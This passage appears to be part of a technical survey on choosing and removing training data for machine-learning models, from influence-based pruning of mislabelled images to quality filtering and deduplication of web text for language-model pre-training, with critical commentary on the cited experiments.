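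The method was much better at finding problems than at fixing them. DPO still made the model more likely to write fan fiction after the researchers filtered it out of the data, and they later found a much larger cluster of such stories in the data from an earlier stage of training. On its page, Goodfire credits the safety improvement to training on a "debugged dataset", but Bhalla and colleagues got their most consistent results by subtracting a score for the unwanted concept from the training reward. That changes the learner, so it is not a data-centric repair, although the diagnosis came from the data.

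In another experiment, Goodfire tied a harmful behaviour more directly to particular examples. During DPO, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 began to comply with some requests it used to refuse. The researchers used a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal signals as input, to flag the preference pairs responsible. Retraining without those pairs cut the behaviour by 63 per cent, more than gradient-based scores achieved. Keeping the pairs but swapping the chosen and rejected answers cut it by 78 per cent, which suggests that many had been labelled the wrong way round.

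## Removing examples from labelled and fine-tuning data

People remove training examples for two reasons. Some examples make the model worse, often because they have the wrong label, and removing them can raise accuracy. Others add little to what the model learns from the rest of the data, and removing them saves computation with little loss of accuracy. The leave-one-out effect is negative for harmful examples and close to zero for redundant ones.

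The procedure is much the same in both cases:

1. Train a model, either fully or for a short time.
2. Use it to score every training example.
3. Rank the examples by score and remove a chosen share.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the rest.
5. Compare it with a model trained on all the data, and with one trained on a random subset of the same size.

Scoring examples can use more computation than the smaller dataset saves, so a score that takes a lot of computation can suit someone who wants accuracy but may not suit someone who wants to save computation.

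### Removing harmful images

Yang and colleagues tested trimming for accuracy on photographs with real annotation errors. CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N each have 50,000 training images, labelled by paid annotators, and 10,000 test images with clean labels. CIFAR-10N has three versions. "Aggregate" takes a majority vote of three annotators (9 per cent wrong labels), "random" uses one annotator's labels (17 per cent wrong), and "worst" uses the least consistent label for each image (40 per cent wrong). Animal-10N is another image set with noisy labels.

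The researchers fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-34 for 100 epochs, scored the training images, removed the 5 per cent with the lowest scores and retrained. They did this five times for each score. Their own score, IP Ensemble, averages the plain gradient product over five variants of the trained model, each with some parameters randomly switched off.

| Score used for the 5% cut | Aggregate | Random | Worst | CIFAR-100N | Animal-10N | Mean |
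|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 91.62 | 90.25 | 85.66 | 56.41 | 80.54 | 80.90 |
| TracIn | 90.48 | 88.09 | 85.18 | 56.47 | 80.12 | 80.07 |
| TDA | 91.95 | 89.87 | 84.02 | 58.91 | 80.57 | 81.06 |
| EK-FAC | 91.76 | 90.47 | 83.25 | 59.91 | 80.89 | 81.26 |
| GEX | 91.81 | 90.68 | 85.64 | 58.47 | 80.78 | 81.49 |
| DataInf | 91.88 | 90.79 | 86.22 | 58.40 | 81.60 | 81.78 |
| LiSSA | 92.13 | 90.98 | 85.97 | 59.24 | 81.93 | 82.05 |
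| Self-LiSSA | 91.91 | 90.66 | 85.73 | 61.56 | 81.23 | 82.22 |
| Plain gradient product | 92.42 | 90.82 | 86.31 | 60.59 | 81.19 | 82.27 |
| Self-TracIn | 92.03 | 90.43 | 86.00 | 61.99 | 81.82 | 82.45 |
| IP Ensemble | 92.26 | 91.28 | 86.50 | 62.25 | 82.35 | 82.93 |

TDA is the method its inventors call SOURCE. GEX averages the plain product over models made by further training. The two "self" scores use an example's own gradient in place of the validation gradient, so Self-TracIn in effect ranks images by the length of their gradients.

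IP Ensemble raised mean accuracy from 80.90 to 82.93 per cent. More than half of that gain comes from CIFAR-100N, where accuracy rose from 56.41 to 62.25 per cent. The average gain on the other four datasets was 1.08 points. On the worst version of CIFAR-10N, deleting 5 per cent of the images could not have removed much of the noise, because even if all 2,500 deleted images had wrong labels, 37 per cent of the remaining labels would still be wrong.

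Some scores made the model worse when used to choose which examples to remove. TracIn fell below the untrimmed model on four of the five datasets, and TDA on two. In all, eight of the 50 results in Yang and colleagues' table failed to beat the untrimmed model, though GEX missed by only 0.02 points. Yang and colleagues write that nearly every result beats the untrimmed model and name only EK-FAC on the worst labels as an exception, but they do call the performance of TracIn and TDA "moderate".

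None of their tables includes a random 5 per cent cut, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the choice of images contributed. The TracIn row is a partial substitute, because TracIn also removed 5 per cent of CIFAR-100N and accuracy barely moved. The gain of nearly 6 points is therefore unlikely to have come just from removing that many images.

Yang and colleagues also do not say which images served as the validation set, and scoring with the test images would inflate the results. They report identical accuracies and standard deviations for dropout rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 on four datasets, which is hard to explain unless the three rows describe the same runs. The gains were smaller with other architectures. Mean accuracy over three of the datasets rose from 68.87 to 70.06 with a vision transformer and from 60.91 to 62.23 with an MLP-Mixer.

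The plain product's speed advantage is also smaller when the time to compute gradients is included. On CIFAR-10N the plain product takes 0.03 seconds and EK-FAC takes 22.54, a ratio of about 750, but these times leave out the gradients, which take another 65 seconds. If both methods need them, the totals are about 65 and 88 seconds.

Simpler scores may work as well as influence-based ones. Chhabra and colleagues also removed 5 per cent of CIFAR-100N, on which accuracy was 57.36 per cent before the removal. Removing images with outlying gradient lengths raised it to 61.40. Influence-based scores gave between 59.48 and 60.73, and three standard rules for spotting wrong labels gave between 60.51 and 60.94. One of those rules uses only the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label. The paper's main comparison does not include random removal either.

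Yang and colleagues also used their score for goals other than accuracy. When they ranked text examples by a mixture of accuracy and fairness, removing the bottom 5 per cent improved both on all three datasets. In another test, an attacker altered some of the test inputs of a logistic regression, which cut mean accuracy from 79.72 to 70.77 per cent. Flipping the labels of the training examples with the worst scores raised it to 78.42 per cent.

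### Scoring examples early in training

A long gradient is a reason to remove an example from noisy data, but on clean data *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) keeps the examples with long gradients and removes the rest. Leaving an example out of one training step changes how fast any other example's loss falls, and the paper shows that this change is at most a constant times the length of the missing gradient. An example with a short gradient therefore can't matter much at that step, though one with a long gradient may not matter either, because its effect can cancel against that of others.

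Their more practical score, EL2N (for "error L2-norm"), needs only the model's predictions:

EL2N = average of ‖p − y‖

Here p is the list of probabilities the model gives to the classes, y has a 1 for the recorded label and 0 elsewhere, and the average runs over several networks. Suppose a network gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to cat, dog and horse. If the label is "cat", the error is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), with a length of 0.37. If the label is "horse", the error is (0.7, 0.2, −0.9), with a length of 1.16.

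Paul and colleagues trained ten networks for a few epochs, averaged each image's score across them and removed the lowest-scoring images. They could discard half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy. For CIFAR-100 they discarded a quarter, and their paper reports a 1 per cent loss of accuracy in one place and no loss in another. Scores from one architecture also worked for another.

Removing examples this way doesn't necessarily save computation. Training ten networks for ten epochs each to score the examples takes 100 epochs in total. If the final model trains for 200 epochs, halving the data saves the equivalent of 100, which only offsets the scoring. The method becomes worthwhile when several models train on the same trimmed dataset.

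An earlier version of the paper also reported that gradient lengths worked on an untrained network with random parameters. *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (Kirsch, 2023) found that this result came from a bug in a software library, and Paul and colleagues corrected the result. The other main results reproduced.

When Paul and colleagues kept 40 per cent of CIFAR-10, they got the best accuracy by discarding the roughly 500 images with the highest scores as well as the low-scoring ones. After they randomised a tenth of the labels, it was best to discard more of the highest-scoring images. Some of the hardest examples are mislabelled or unrepresentative, so a rule that keeps hard examples will also keep labelling errors when the data is noisy. Accuracy also fell sharply when they kept very few examples, and they suggest this is because the hardest images leave whole groups of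 ordinary ones unrepresented.

### Matching the gradient of the full dataset

A different approach is to choose a subset that trains the model in the same direction as the full dataset. Mirzasoleiman, Bilmes and Leskovec (2019), in *Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models*, call their method CRAIG. A coreset is a small weighted subset that stands in for the whole. CRAIG looks for the smallest subset S, with a weight γ_j for each member, such that

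‖Σ_i ∇ℓ(z_i; θ) − Σ_(j in S) γ_j ∇ℓ(z_j; θ)‖ ≤ ε

for every value of the parameters θ. The first sum runs over the full dataset.

Finding the best subset S is computationally intractable, so CRAIG approximates it. It assigns every example to the member of S with the most similar gradient, and weights each member by the number of examples assigned to it. The error in the total gradient can't exceed the sum of the distances between each example's gradient and that of its assigned member. A greedy algorithm builds S by repeatedly adding the example that reduces this sum the most.

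In the five-number example, the gradient on an entry z is θ − z, so the distance between two entries' gradients is the difference between the entries. From 1, 2, 3, 2 and 12, the algorithm picks a 2 and then the 12. The 2 represents four entries and the 12 represents only itself, so the weighted mean is (4 × 2 + 12)/5 = 4, the same as the mean of all five. CRAIG keeps the bad entry because it is designed to reproduce the model that the full dataset would give, including the effect of any errors in the data.

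For some convex models, such as logistic regression, the distances between inputs bound the distances between gradients, so CRAIG can choose the subset before training starts. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues prove that training on the subset reaches a solution close to the full-data one in about as many epochs, and each epoch is shorter. They report speedups of up to 6 times for logistic regression and 3 times for neural networks. The proof does not cover neural networks, whose losses aren't convex.

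### Hard examples, easy examples and the size of the pool

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) asked in *Beyond neural scaling laws* how much trimming a dataset could help in principle. A model's error usually falls as a power law in the amount of data, with a small exponent, so going from 3 to 2 per cent error might take ten times as many examples. This suggests that most new examples add little.

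Their theory uses a perceptron, a model that classifies an input x by the sign of a weighted sum. A "teacher" perceptron labels random inputs, and the experimenter trims the data as follows:

1. Train a "probe" perceptron briefly.
2. Compute each example's margin, which is large when the example lies far on the correct side of the probe's decision boundary. Large margins mean easy examples.
3. Keep a fraction f of the examples, either the hardest or the easiest.
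4. Train a new perceptron on them.

Which examples to keep depends on how many there are per parameter. When there are few, keeping the easy ones works better, because the model still has to learn roughly where the decision boundary is. When there are many, keeping the hard ones works better, because they locate the boundary more exactly and the easy ones are redundant. Sorscher and colleagues found the same pattern in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10.

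With random data, the perceptron's error falls in proportion to 1/n, so halving it takes twice as many examples. If f, the fraction of the pool kept, stays fixed, keeping the hardest examples reduces the error quickly at first and then at the same 1/n rate. But if f shrinks as the pool grows, the error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, halving each time a fixed number is added. The pool must then grow faster than the trimmed dataset, so this method reduces the amount of training but not the amount of data to collect.

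Exponential improvement also requires a nearly perfect probe. If the probe's boundary is 10 degrees from the teacher's and data is abundant, there is no benefit in keeping less than 24 per cent of the pool. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46 per cent.

Sorscher and colleagues compared ten practical scores for choosing which ImageNet images to keep. Most scaled poorly, although most still beat random selection. One of the best scores measures memorisation, meaning how much an image's presence in the training set raises the probability of its correct label, but it takes a great deal of computation. They proposed a score that needs less computation and no labels. It groups images by the features of a pre-trained network and counts those far from the centre of their group as hard. With this score they discarded 20 per cent of ImageNet with almost no loss of accuracy. Removing images by any of the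 scores increased the imbalance in class sizes, so they partly rebalanced the classes.

Fine-tuning allowed much more of the data to be removed. A vision transformer pretrained on a large image collection did as well when fine-tuned on a tenth of CIFAR-10 as on all of it.

### Random subsets are hard to beat

Random selection takes almost no computation and keeps a representative sample of the data. The survey *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) explains that a random subset still covers most of a large, repetitive dataset, but that random selection tends to work less well once more than 90 per cent of the data is removed.

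*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that ranking examples by a score is generally unsuitable for keeping 30 per cent of the data or less, and so cannot beat the power law. Sorscher and colleagues' theory, however, predicts the largest gains from such deep cuts.

In language-model fine-tuning, *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) compared random selection with five difficulty-based scores. Random selection was competitive at every dataset size and often the best. Half the data gave almost the same accuracy as all of it, whichever method chose the half, which left little room for any score to beat random selection.

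*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It reports that models trained on a selected tenth of the data beat the full-data model on nearly every evaluation. This is good evidence that some of the full dataset is not worth training on. It is weaker evidence for any particular selection rule, because several rules succeeded and a random tenth might also have beaten the full dataset.

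Selection can beat random choice when it has a clear target. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) tested published selection methods on pools of millions of examples and found that many did worse than random selection. One method, RDS, did better than random selection even at equal compute. It compares the model's internal representations of training examples with those of examples from the target task, and picks the most similar training examples.

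### When wrong labels change the answer

Sorscher and colleagues' teacher never mislabels anything. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, extend the theory to training data with errors. Their model has three directions in the space of inputs, each of which labels an input by which side of a boundary it falls on:

- The truth labels the test data.
- The generator labels the training data.
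- The pruning oracle decides which training examples to keep.

The angle between the generator and the truth determines the rate of wrong labels. At 18 degrees, a tenth of 180, the generator mislabels 10 per cent of the examples. The oracle can keep hard examples, which lie near its boundary, or easy ones, which lie far from it. In another version, it also rejects examples whose labels differ from the oracle's.

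Their theorem on the best strategy compares all rules of this kind that keep the same share of the data. It applies when there are many examples per parameter and the penalty on large parameters is negligible. When the oracle is nearly perfect, keeping the hardest examples gives the lowest error if the generator is also nearly perfect, and keeping the easiest gives the lowest error if the generator is poor.

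This is because a poor generator makes most of its mistakes near the true boundary, so keeping the hard examples also keeps the wrong labels. With the generator that is 18 degrees off and inputs that have a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, 38 per cent of labels are wrong at a distance of 0.1 from the true boundary. At a distance of 1, only about 0.1 per cent are wrong.

The theorem determines which examples to keep but not how many. To study this, Dohmatob and colleagues calculated and simulated results for four cases, with a small or large dataset and a good or poor generator. They compared keeping hard examples with random selection. Using all the data was best in every case except the one with a large dataset and a good generator, where aggressive trimming was best.

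They also tested the theory on ImageNet, using a trained network to both label and select images. Keeping easy examples worked better when that network had trained on 160,000 images, while keeping hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million.

### Mathematical reasoning with 1,000 examples

Dohmatob and colleagues apply their theory to an apparent contradiction in language-model research. LIMO and s1, two projects from 2025, fine-tuned models on small, carefully chosen sets of mathematics problems with worked solutions, and got better results than much larger datasets had given. Other researchers found that more data helped. The table combines results that Dohmatob and colleagues collected for AIME, an American school mathematics competition. All the results use the same starting model, Qwen2.5-32B.

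| Fine-tuning examples | Average AIME score | Score on the hardest AIME questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 56.7% | 28.4% |
| 2,000 | – | 35.4% |
| 10,000 | – | 52.1% |
| 59,000 | 53.3% | – |
| 114,000 | 50.2% | 47.9% |
| 1 million | – | 64.9% |

The 56.7 per cent result used 1,000 examples selected from the 59,000, whereas the 28.4 per cent result used 1,000 from a different collection, OpenR1-Math.

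Dohmatob and colleagues attribute the contrast to the quality of the generator, which they identify with the base model. They argue that the model is already strong on most AIME questions, so a few hard examples refine its skills. It is weak on the hardest questions and needs much more data to build the skills it lacks.

The results support a weaker claim, that the small dataset roughly matched the large one, which is still remarkable for a sixtieth of the examples. AIME 2024 had 30 questions, so 56.7 and 53.3 per cent amount to 17 and 16 correct answers, and a lead of one question does not show that the other 58,000 examples did harm. On the hardest questions, scores fell between 10,000 and 114,000 examples before rising again, so the source of the data seems to matter as well as the amount. The results also come from several papers, which may differ in other ways.

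The theory fits this case loosely. It has the generator label the training data, whereas the solutions in LIMO and s1 come from a separate large model such as DeepSeek's R1, as Dohmatob and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper. So the base model's weakness on hard questions doesn't make the training solutions wrong. It is also odd to call a model strong on average when it scores 16.5 per cent before fine-tuning.

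A more basic limit is that the theory describes a linear classifier that learns only from the examples it receives, with inputs drawn from a normal distribution. A language model already has skills from pre-training when fine-tuning begins, and 1,000 examples may be enough to bring those out. The theory cannot represent earlier training, or a model that learns new features during training. Dohmatob and colleagues leave non-linear models to future work. Their formulas matched simulations with an average error of 1.8 per cent, but those simulations also used linear models.

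### Choosing fine-tuning data by influence

Influence scores can be used to choose fine-tuning data by its estimated effect on a task. In *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025) applied them to the LIMO dataset. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the full dataset and tested the model on 500 mathematics problems before and after. They then used EK-FAC to estimate how much each training example contributed to the answers that changed from wrong to right, and to those that changed from right to wrong. Their best rule removed the 10 per cent of examples that contributed least to the first group and most to the second.

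| Training data | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | AMC23 | AIME24 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 59.6 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 29.7 |
| All of LIMO | 77.2 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| Random 10% removed | 78.4 | 8.7 | 10.9 | 0.4 | 15.1 |
| 10% removed by influence | 81.1 | 8.8 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 16.5 |

The first four columns are mathematics tests and GPQA is a science test. Removing a random tenth of the data gave better scores than removing nothing on all five tests. On OlympiadBench, random removal improved the score nearly as much as influence-based removal did.

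Each row comes from a single training run, so chance may explain some of the differences. Removing data also shortened training, because the number of epochs stayed at ten, and the shorter training may itself have helped. Fine-tuning on mathematics had sharply lowered the science score, and removing data made that drop smaller. The clearest evidence for the influence scores is on GSM8K, where using them to choose which examples to remove gave a result 2.7 points higher than removing examples at random.

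The choice of examples did not clearly carry over to another model. When Humane and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the data chosen with Llama, no method was consistently best. Harmful examples may also be hard to find in LIMO, because its makers had already filtered it heavily.

Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation*, worked with a much larger and less selective collection. For each of six target tasks, they chose 10,000 examples from 200,000 pairs of instructions and answers. To choose them, they looked for the example weights that would most reduce the loss on the target task after one training step. The full calculation includes curvature, but they found they could leave it out at ordinary fine-tuning learning rates. They also found no benefit in using the weights during training. The simplified method is close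 to the plain gradient product, with all gradients scaled to the same length so that short answers don't get an advantage.

Computing 200,000 gradients would take about as much work as an epoch of training, so Nikdan and colleagues compute them for only 4,096 "landmark" examples. They summarize how the model's early layers respond to each remaining example, which takes little compute, and use that summary to describe the example as a mixture of landmarks. They then estimate its score from the landmarks' scores.

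| Model | Influence Distillation | RDS+ | Mid-perplexity | All 200,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | +2.30 | +1.85 | −0.65 | +2.30 |
| Llama3.2-3B | +0.77 | +1.65 | −0.42 | +0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +6.52 | +4.28 | +0.90 | +7.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.18 | −0.28 | −0.40 | 0.00 |

The figures are average gains in points over 10,000 random examples. RDS+ is a version of RDS, and the mid-perplexity method picks examples that the model finds neither easy nor hard to predict. It did worse than random selection on three of the four models, which is consistent with the poor results of difficulty scores elsewhere.

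Influence Distillation beat random selection on all four, but the gains varied widely. The 6.52-point average gain for Qwen2.5-1.5B came almost entirely from one reading test, SQuAD, where the score rose from 16.5 to 54.4 with a standard deviation of 13 points. The average gain on the other five tasks was 0.24 points. For Qwen2.5-3B, training on the full dataset was no better than training on a random twentieth of it, so no selection method had much room to improve on random selection.

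The method also used 8 to 500 examples of each target task, which random selection did not. A developer who wants a generally capable model has no such target. Nikdan and colleagues suggest using a small set of high-quality examples instead. They expect pre-training to need repeated selection, because the gradients change too much over a long run for a single selection to stay good.

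## Filtering web text for language models

A language model's pre-training data runs to trillions of tokens, too many to score by computing a gradient for each example, so the people who assemble it rely on simple rules and small classifiers. They discard most of what they collect. Stricter filters have produced better models in many controlled comparisons, including the DCLM contest. But some recent experiments suggest that a large enough model, trained for long enough, does best on unfiltered web text.

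### From web page to training document

Common Crawl is the usual source of raw web text. Its November 2026 crawl alone covered 2.20 billion pages and 382 tebibytes, according to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). About 768 million of the page addresses were new to the archive, so the crawler had already visited nearly two thirds.

A pipeline starts by extracting readable text from HTML, the code of a web page. The choice of extraction program affects how well the trained model handles tables and code. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) reports score differences of up to 10 percentage points on WikiTQ, a test of questions about tables, and 3 points on HumanEval, a programming test.

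The next filters apply rules to each document separately. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran several standard filters on the same random sample of Common Crawl, which shows how much each one removes.

| Filter | What it does | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Keeps documents with at least two uses of common English words such as "the" and "with" | 50.4% |
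| Repetition | Drops documents in which too many lines, paragraphs or word sequences repeat | 45.3% |
| English | Drops documents that a small classifier considers unlikely to be English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Applies all of the above and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Adds deduplication and a quality classifier to RefinedWeb | 2.1% |

Developers choose their own thresholds. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which describes a family of small models for personal devices, kept documents of 50 to 100,000 words with an English score of at least 0.65.

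Deduplication compares documents with each other, but checking every pair among billions is impractical, so many pipelines use a shortcut called MinHash. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of five tokens, converts each run into a random-looking number with a hash function, and keeps the smallest number. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals the share of their combined distinct runs that appear in both. MinHash repeats this with many hash functions and divides the resulting numbers into groups called bands.

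Fang and colleagues, in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, used 14 bands of nine numbers. Two documents count as near-copies if all nine numbers agree in at least one band. If the documents share a fraction s of their runs, this happens with probability

1 − (1 − s⁹)¹⁴

which is about 3 per cent when s is 0.5, 87 per cent when it is 0.8 and 99.9 per cent when it is 0.9.

*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a pipeline that began with 25.25 trillion tokens from 152 open datasets. Deduplication removed 2.13 trillion of them, and a filter for 13-word sequences that also occur in benchmarks removed another 13.66 billion. For *MobileLLM-R2*, deduplication removed 11.6 per cent of the tokens, mostly because several of the source datasets came from Common Crawl.

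Removing every duplicate does not always improve a model, because people tend to copy good documents. Fang and colleagues drew 138 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline in several ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each sample. The model trained on a uniform random sample scored 44.4 on Core, but the score fell to 41.7 when they first reduced every document to one copy. The uniform sample contained few repeats, but a document with many copies was more likely to be included. When they kept only documents with at least seven copies and reduced each to one copy, the score was 45.8, although this discarded over 96 per cent of the documents. Leaving the copies in the sample gave the lowest score, 34.1.

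### What the quality classifier learns to prefer

The last filter in the DCLM recipe is a classifier trained to distinguish a reference set of good documents from random web pages. The pipeline keeps the documents the classifier rates most likely to belong to the reference set.

In *The Data-Quality Illusion*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) tested whether this filtering selects web pages that resemble the reference set. They trained models of 350 million parameters on filtered versions of RedPajama-V2, a web dataset of 32 trillion tokens, using several reference sets and varying how much text they kept. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a school science test. But with most reference sets, the models' loss on the reference text fell at first and then rose as the filter tightened. With two of the sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the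 reference text worse than a model trained on unfiltered data.

The reason lies in what the classifier computes. An ideal classifier gives document x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref and p_web are the document's probabilities under the reference set and the pool. Suppose recipes make up 10 per cent of the reference set and 20 per cent of the web, while mathematical proofs make up 1 per cent of the reference set and 0.1 per cent of the web. A recipe scores 10/30, or 0.33, and a proof scores 1/1.1, or 0.91. The filter takes the proofs first, even though the reference set has ten times as many recipes. A high score means that a document is unusual for the web as well as typical of the reference set.

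To check this explanation, Nait Saada and colleagues divided one reference set into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter tightened, the models got steadily better at predicting the top-scoring part and much worse at predicting the bottom-scoring part. The top part was also closer to ARC-Easy in content, which explains how the test scores could rise while average prediction got worse. The final version, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (ICML 2026), adds that training on the filtered text can work better than training on the reference set, even when the reference set is large enough to train on.

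They also proposed a test of whether a filter measures general quality. Clean text should be easier to learn from, so a model trained on it should predict even dirty text better than a model trained on dirty text does. This held when the researchers corrupted data themselves by shuffling tokens, but not for the subsets that the classifiers picked, which suggests that the classifiers' scores mostly reflect style and subject.

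The benchmark gains are real, but they come partly from selecting text that resembles the benchmarks. The best reference set for raising ARC-Easy scores was ARC-Easy itself. Pages that contain leaked test questions may also score well on quality filters. According to Common Crawl's *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*, Godey and colleagues found in their work on the Gaperon models that neural quality filters amplify benchmark contamination. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) warns that standard quality filters also discard obscure pages, where rare facts are concentrated. Its developers used a model to rewrite rejected pages, which yielded 500 billion tokens of clean text.

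Held sorts documents into 200 groups by topic and quality and uses small training runs to decide how often to sample from each group, rather than discarding low-scoring documents as a final step.

### The case against filtering

Mohri and colleagues asked how good a model each dataset can produce when compute is no object. They define the value of a dataset D as

L*(D) = min over M and N of ℓ(A(D, M, N))

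where M is the number of parameters, N is the number of training steps and ℓ is the loss on held-out text. Each dataset therefore gets the model size and training length that suit it best, and the learner is otherwise the same.

Common Crawl was too large to use in full, so they took a random sample of 670 million tokens and applied the five filters in the table above. They trained models of increasing size, starting at 15 million parameters, for between part of an epoch and many epochs, and tuned the weight decay. They measured the average loss on three text collections, C4, FineWeb-Edu and the synthetic Cosmopedia.

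At 15 million parameters, models trained on the unfiltered pool did worse than those trained on data from the four looser filters, and showed no sign of catching up even after 100 billion training tokens. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered pool than on data from any of the five filters, and larger models reached that point sooner. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered pool.

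The DCLM filter leaves only about 14 million tokens of such a small pool, too few to train a large model properly. The researchers therefore also tested 100 million tokens of DCLM-filtered text, more than RefinedWeb had, but training on the unfiltered pool still gave better results.

They then deliberately added junk to the pool, using documents of random letter strings in one test and fresh web documents with their words in random order in another. The shuffled text came to as much as eight times the size of the original pool. Both kinds of junk hurt the smallest model. In a model with 330 million parameters, random strings did less harm, and after about 11 billion training tokens, all but the largest amount of shuffled text gave better results than the original pool alone. A shuffled document about France still contains "France" and "Paris", so a model can learn that the words go together.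 The one clear harm from shuffled text was to predictions of a document's first token, when the model cannot yet tell whether the text is shuffled.

The researchers suggest that a large model can keep what it learns from junk apart from what it learns from good text. They illustrate this with a linear network that has to learn several tasks with non-overlapping inputs. If the network has rank r, its lowest possible loss exceeds the unavoidable noise by

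σ²_(r+1) + … + σ²_ρ

where the σ's are the singular values of the combined problem, from largest to smallest, and ρ is how many there are. If these are 3, 2 and 1, a network of rank 1 has an excess loss of 5, one of rank 2 has an excess of 1, and one of rank 3 has none. A network with enough capacity loses nothing by learning junk tasks as well.

Documents that state falsehoods are a different matter. A model that often reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen will presumably learn it. A second formula in the paper describes when a filter helps with this. Let P be the share of relevant training examples that support the right answer. The filter reduces the loss on the question by

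−log [P + (1 − P) × (share of wrong examples kept / share of right examples kept)]

If a filter keeps 80 per cent of the right examples and 40 per cent of the wrong ones, the loss falls by 0.29 when P is 0.5, but by only 0.05 when P is 0.9. A very strict filter that keeps 2 per cent of the right examples and 4 per cent of the wrong ones raises the loss.

The researchers argue that P is already high on the web. They searched Common Crawl for documents related to questions from four MMLU subjects and used GPT-5-mini to classify them. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it. The imbalance was similar or greater in the other three subjects. All four subjects have rare, easily searched keywords, so the results might differ for contested topics.

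### How much compute it would take

A pool of 670 million tokens is tiny, and the advantage of leaving it unfiltered takes longer to appear in larger pools. In experiments by Mohri and colleagues, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text needed about one epoch on the 670-million-token pool to beat the best result with RefinedWeb filtering, three on a pool of 2 billion and ten on a pool of 10 billion. A 15-fold larger pool therefore required about 150 times as many training tokens. Larger models needed fewer epochs, and a model with 80 million parameters never beat the filtered result on the largest pool.

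The researchers extrapolated from these crossing points to the 240-trillion-token DCLM pool. They got about 10³⁰ floating-point operations (FLOP) whether they assumed 600 training tokens per parameter or four epochs. They put the largest current pre-training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 1/2,000 of that estimate, and cited a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030.

The two estimates agree, but they describe very different training runs, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. At 10³⁰ FLOP, assuming 600 tokens per parameter gives a model of roughly 17 trillion parameters trained for about 40 epochs, while assuming four epochs gives about 170 trillion parameters. The extrapolation also covers a 24,000-fold increase in pool size, and some of the crossing points it is based on are themselves projections from shorter runs. The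 result is a reasonable order-of-magnitude guess and applies to only one filter.

Mohri and colleagues list further limits of their study. They trained only dense transformers, with no curriculum, no weighting of documents and no later fine-tuning. The full Common Crawl has a larger share of duplicates than their samples do. Their text predates 2023, so it has little AI-generated content, and nobody knows whether more AI-generated text would do harm. They expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is the bottleneck.

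### Repeating filtered text

The choice is often between training on good text many times and training on mediocre text once. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) studied this choice in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, using CLIP models and the 128 million captioned images of DataComp's medium scale. One popular filter keeps the 10% of pairs whose images and captions match best. After 128 million training samples, the model trained on filtered pairs scored 7.5 points higher, on average over 18 tasks, than the model trained on unfiltered data. After about 450 million samples, when each filtered pair had been used about 35 times, the model trained on unfiltered data scored higher.

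They model this with a law for the error y after n samples:

y = a·n^b + d

Here b is negative, and more negative values mean more useful data. Repetition weakens b, so its value on pass k + 1 is b × (1/2)^(k/τ), where τ is the number of repetitions needed to halve it. The estimates of b were −0.18 for the best tenth of the pool and −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. If τ is 4, the value for the best tenth weakens to −0.09 on the fifth pass, so fresh data from the fourth-best tenth are then more useful.

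The best filter therefore depends on the length of training. According to their curves, keeping the top 10 per cent worked best on ImageNet up to about 100 million samples, the top 20 per cent up to 350 million, and the top 30 per cent after that. These thresholds may not carry over to larger pools or to language models, which learn differently. CLIP compares each image with many captions, so doubling the pool quadruples the number of possible comparisons, and repetition may do less damage than it does in language models.

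For language models, *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* reached a conclusion more favourable to filters. Training for ten epochs on DCLM-Baseline produced better models than training for one epoch on ten times as much RefinedWeb text, at several compute budgets. This result required a change in the learner, as the Core scores of models with 12.6 billion parameters show. All of these models were trained on DCLM-Baseline for 252 billion tokens in total.

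| Epochs | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

Training for ten epochs reduced performance by 6.1 points with the usual weight decay and by 2.7 points with double that amount. Fang and colleagues recommend raising weight decay in proportion to the square root of the number of epochs. For ten epochs, that means about tripling it, which did slightly worse here than doubling it.

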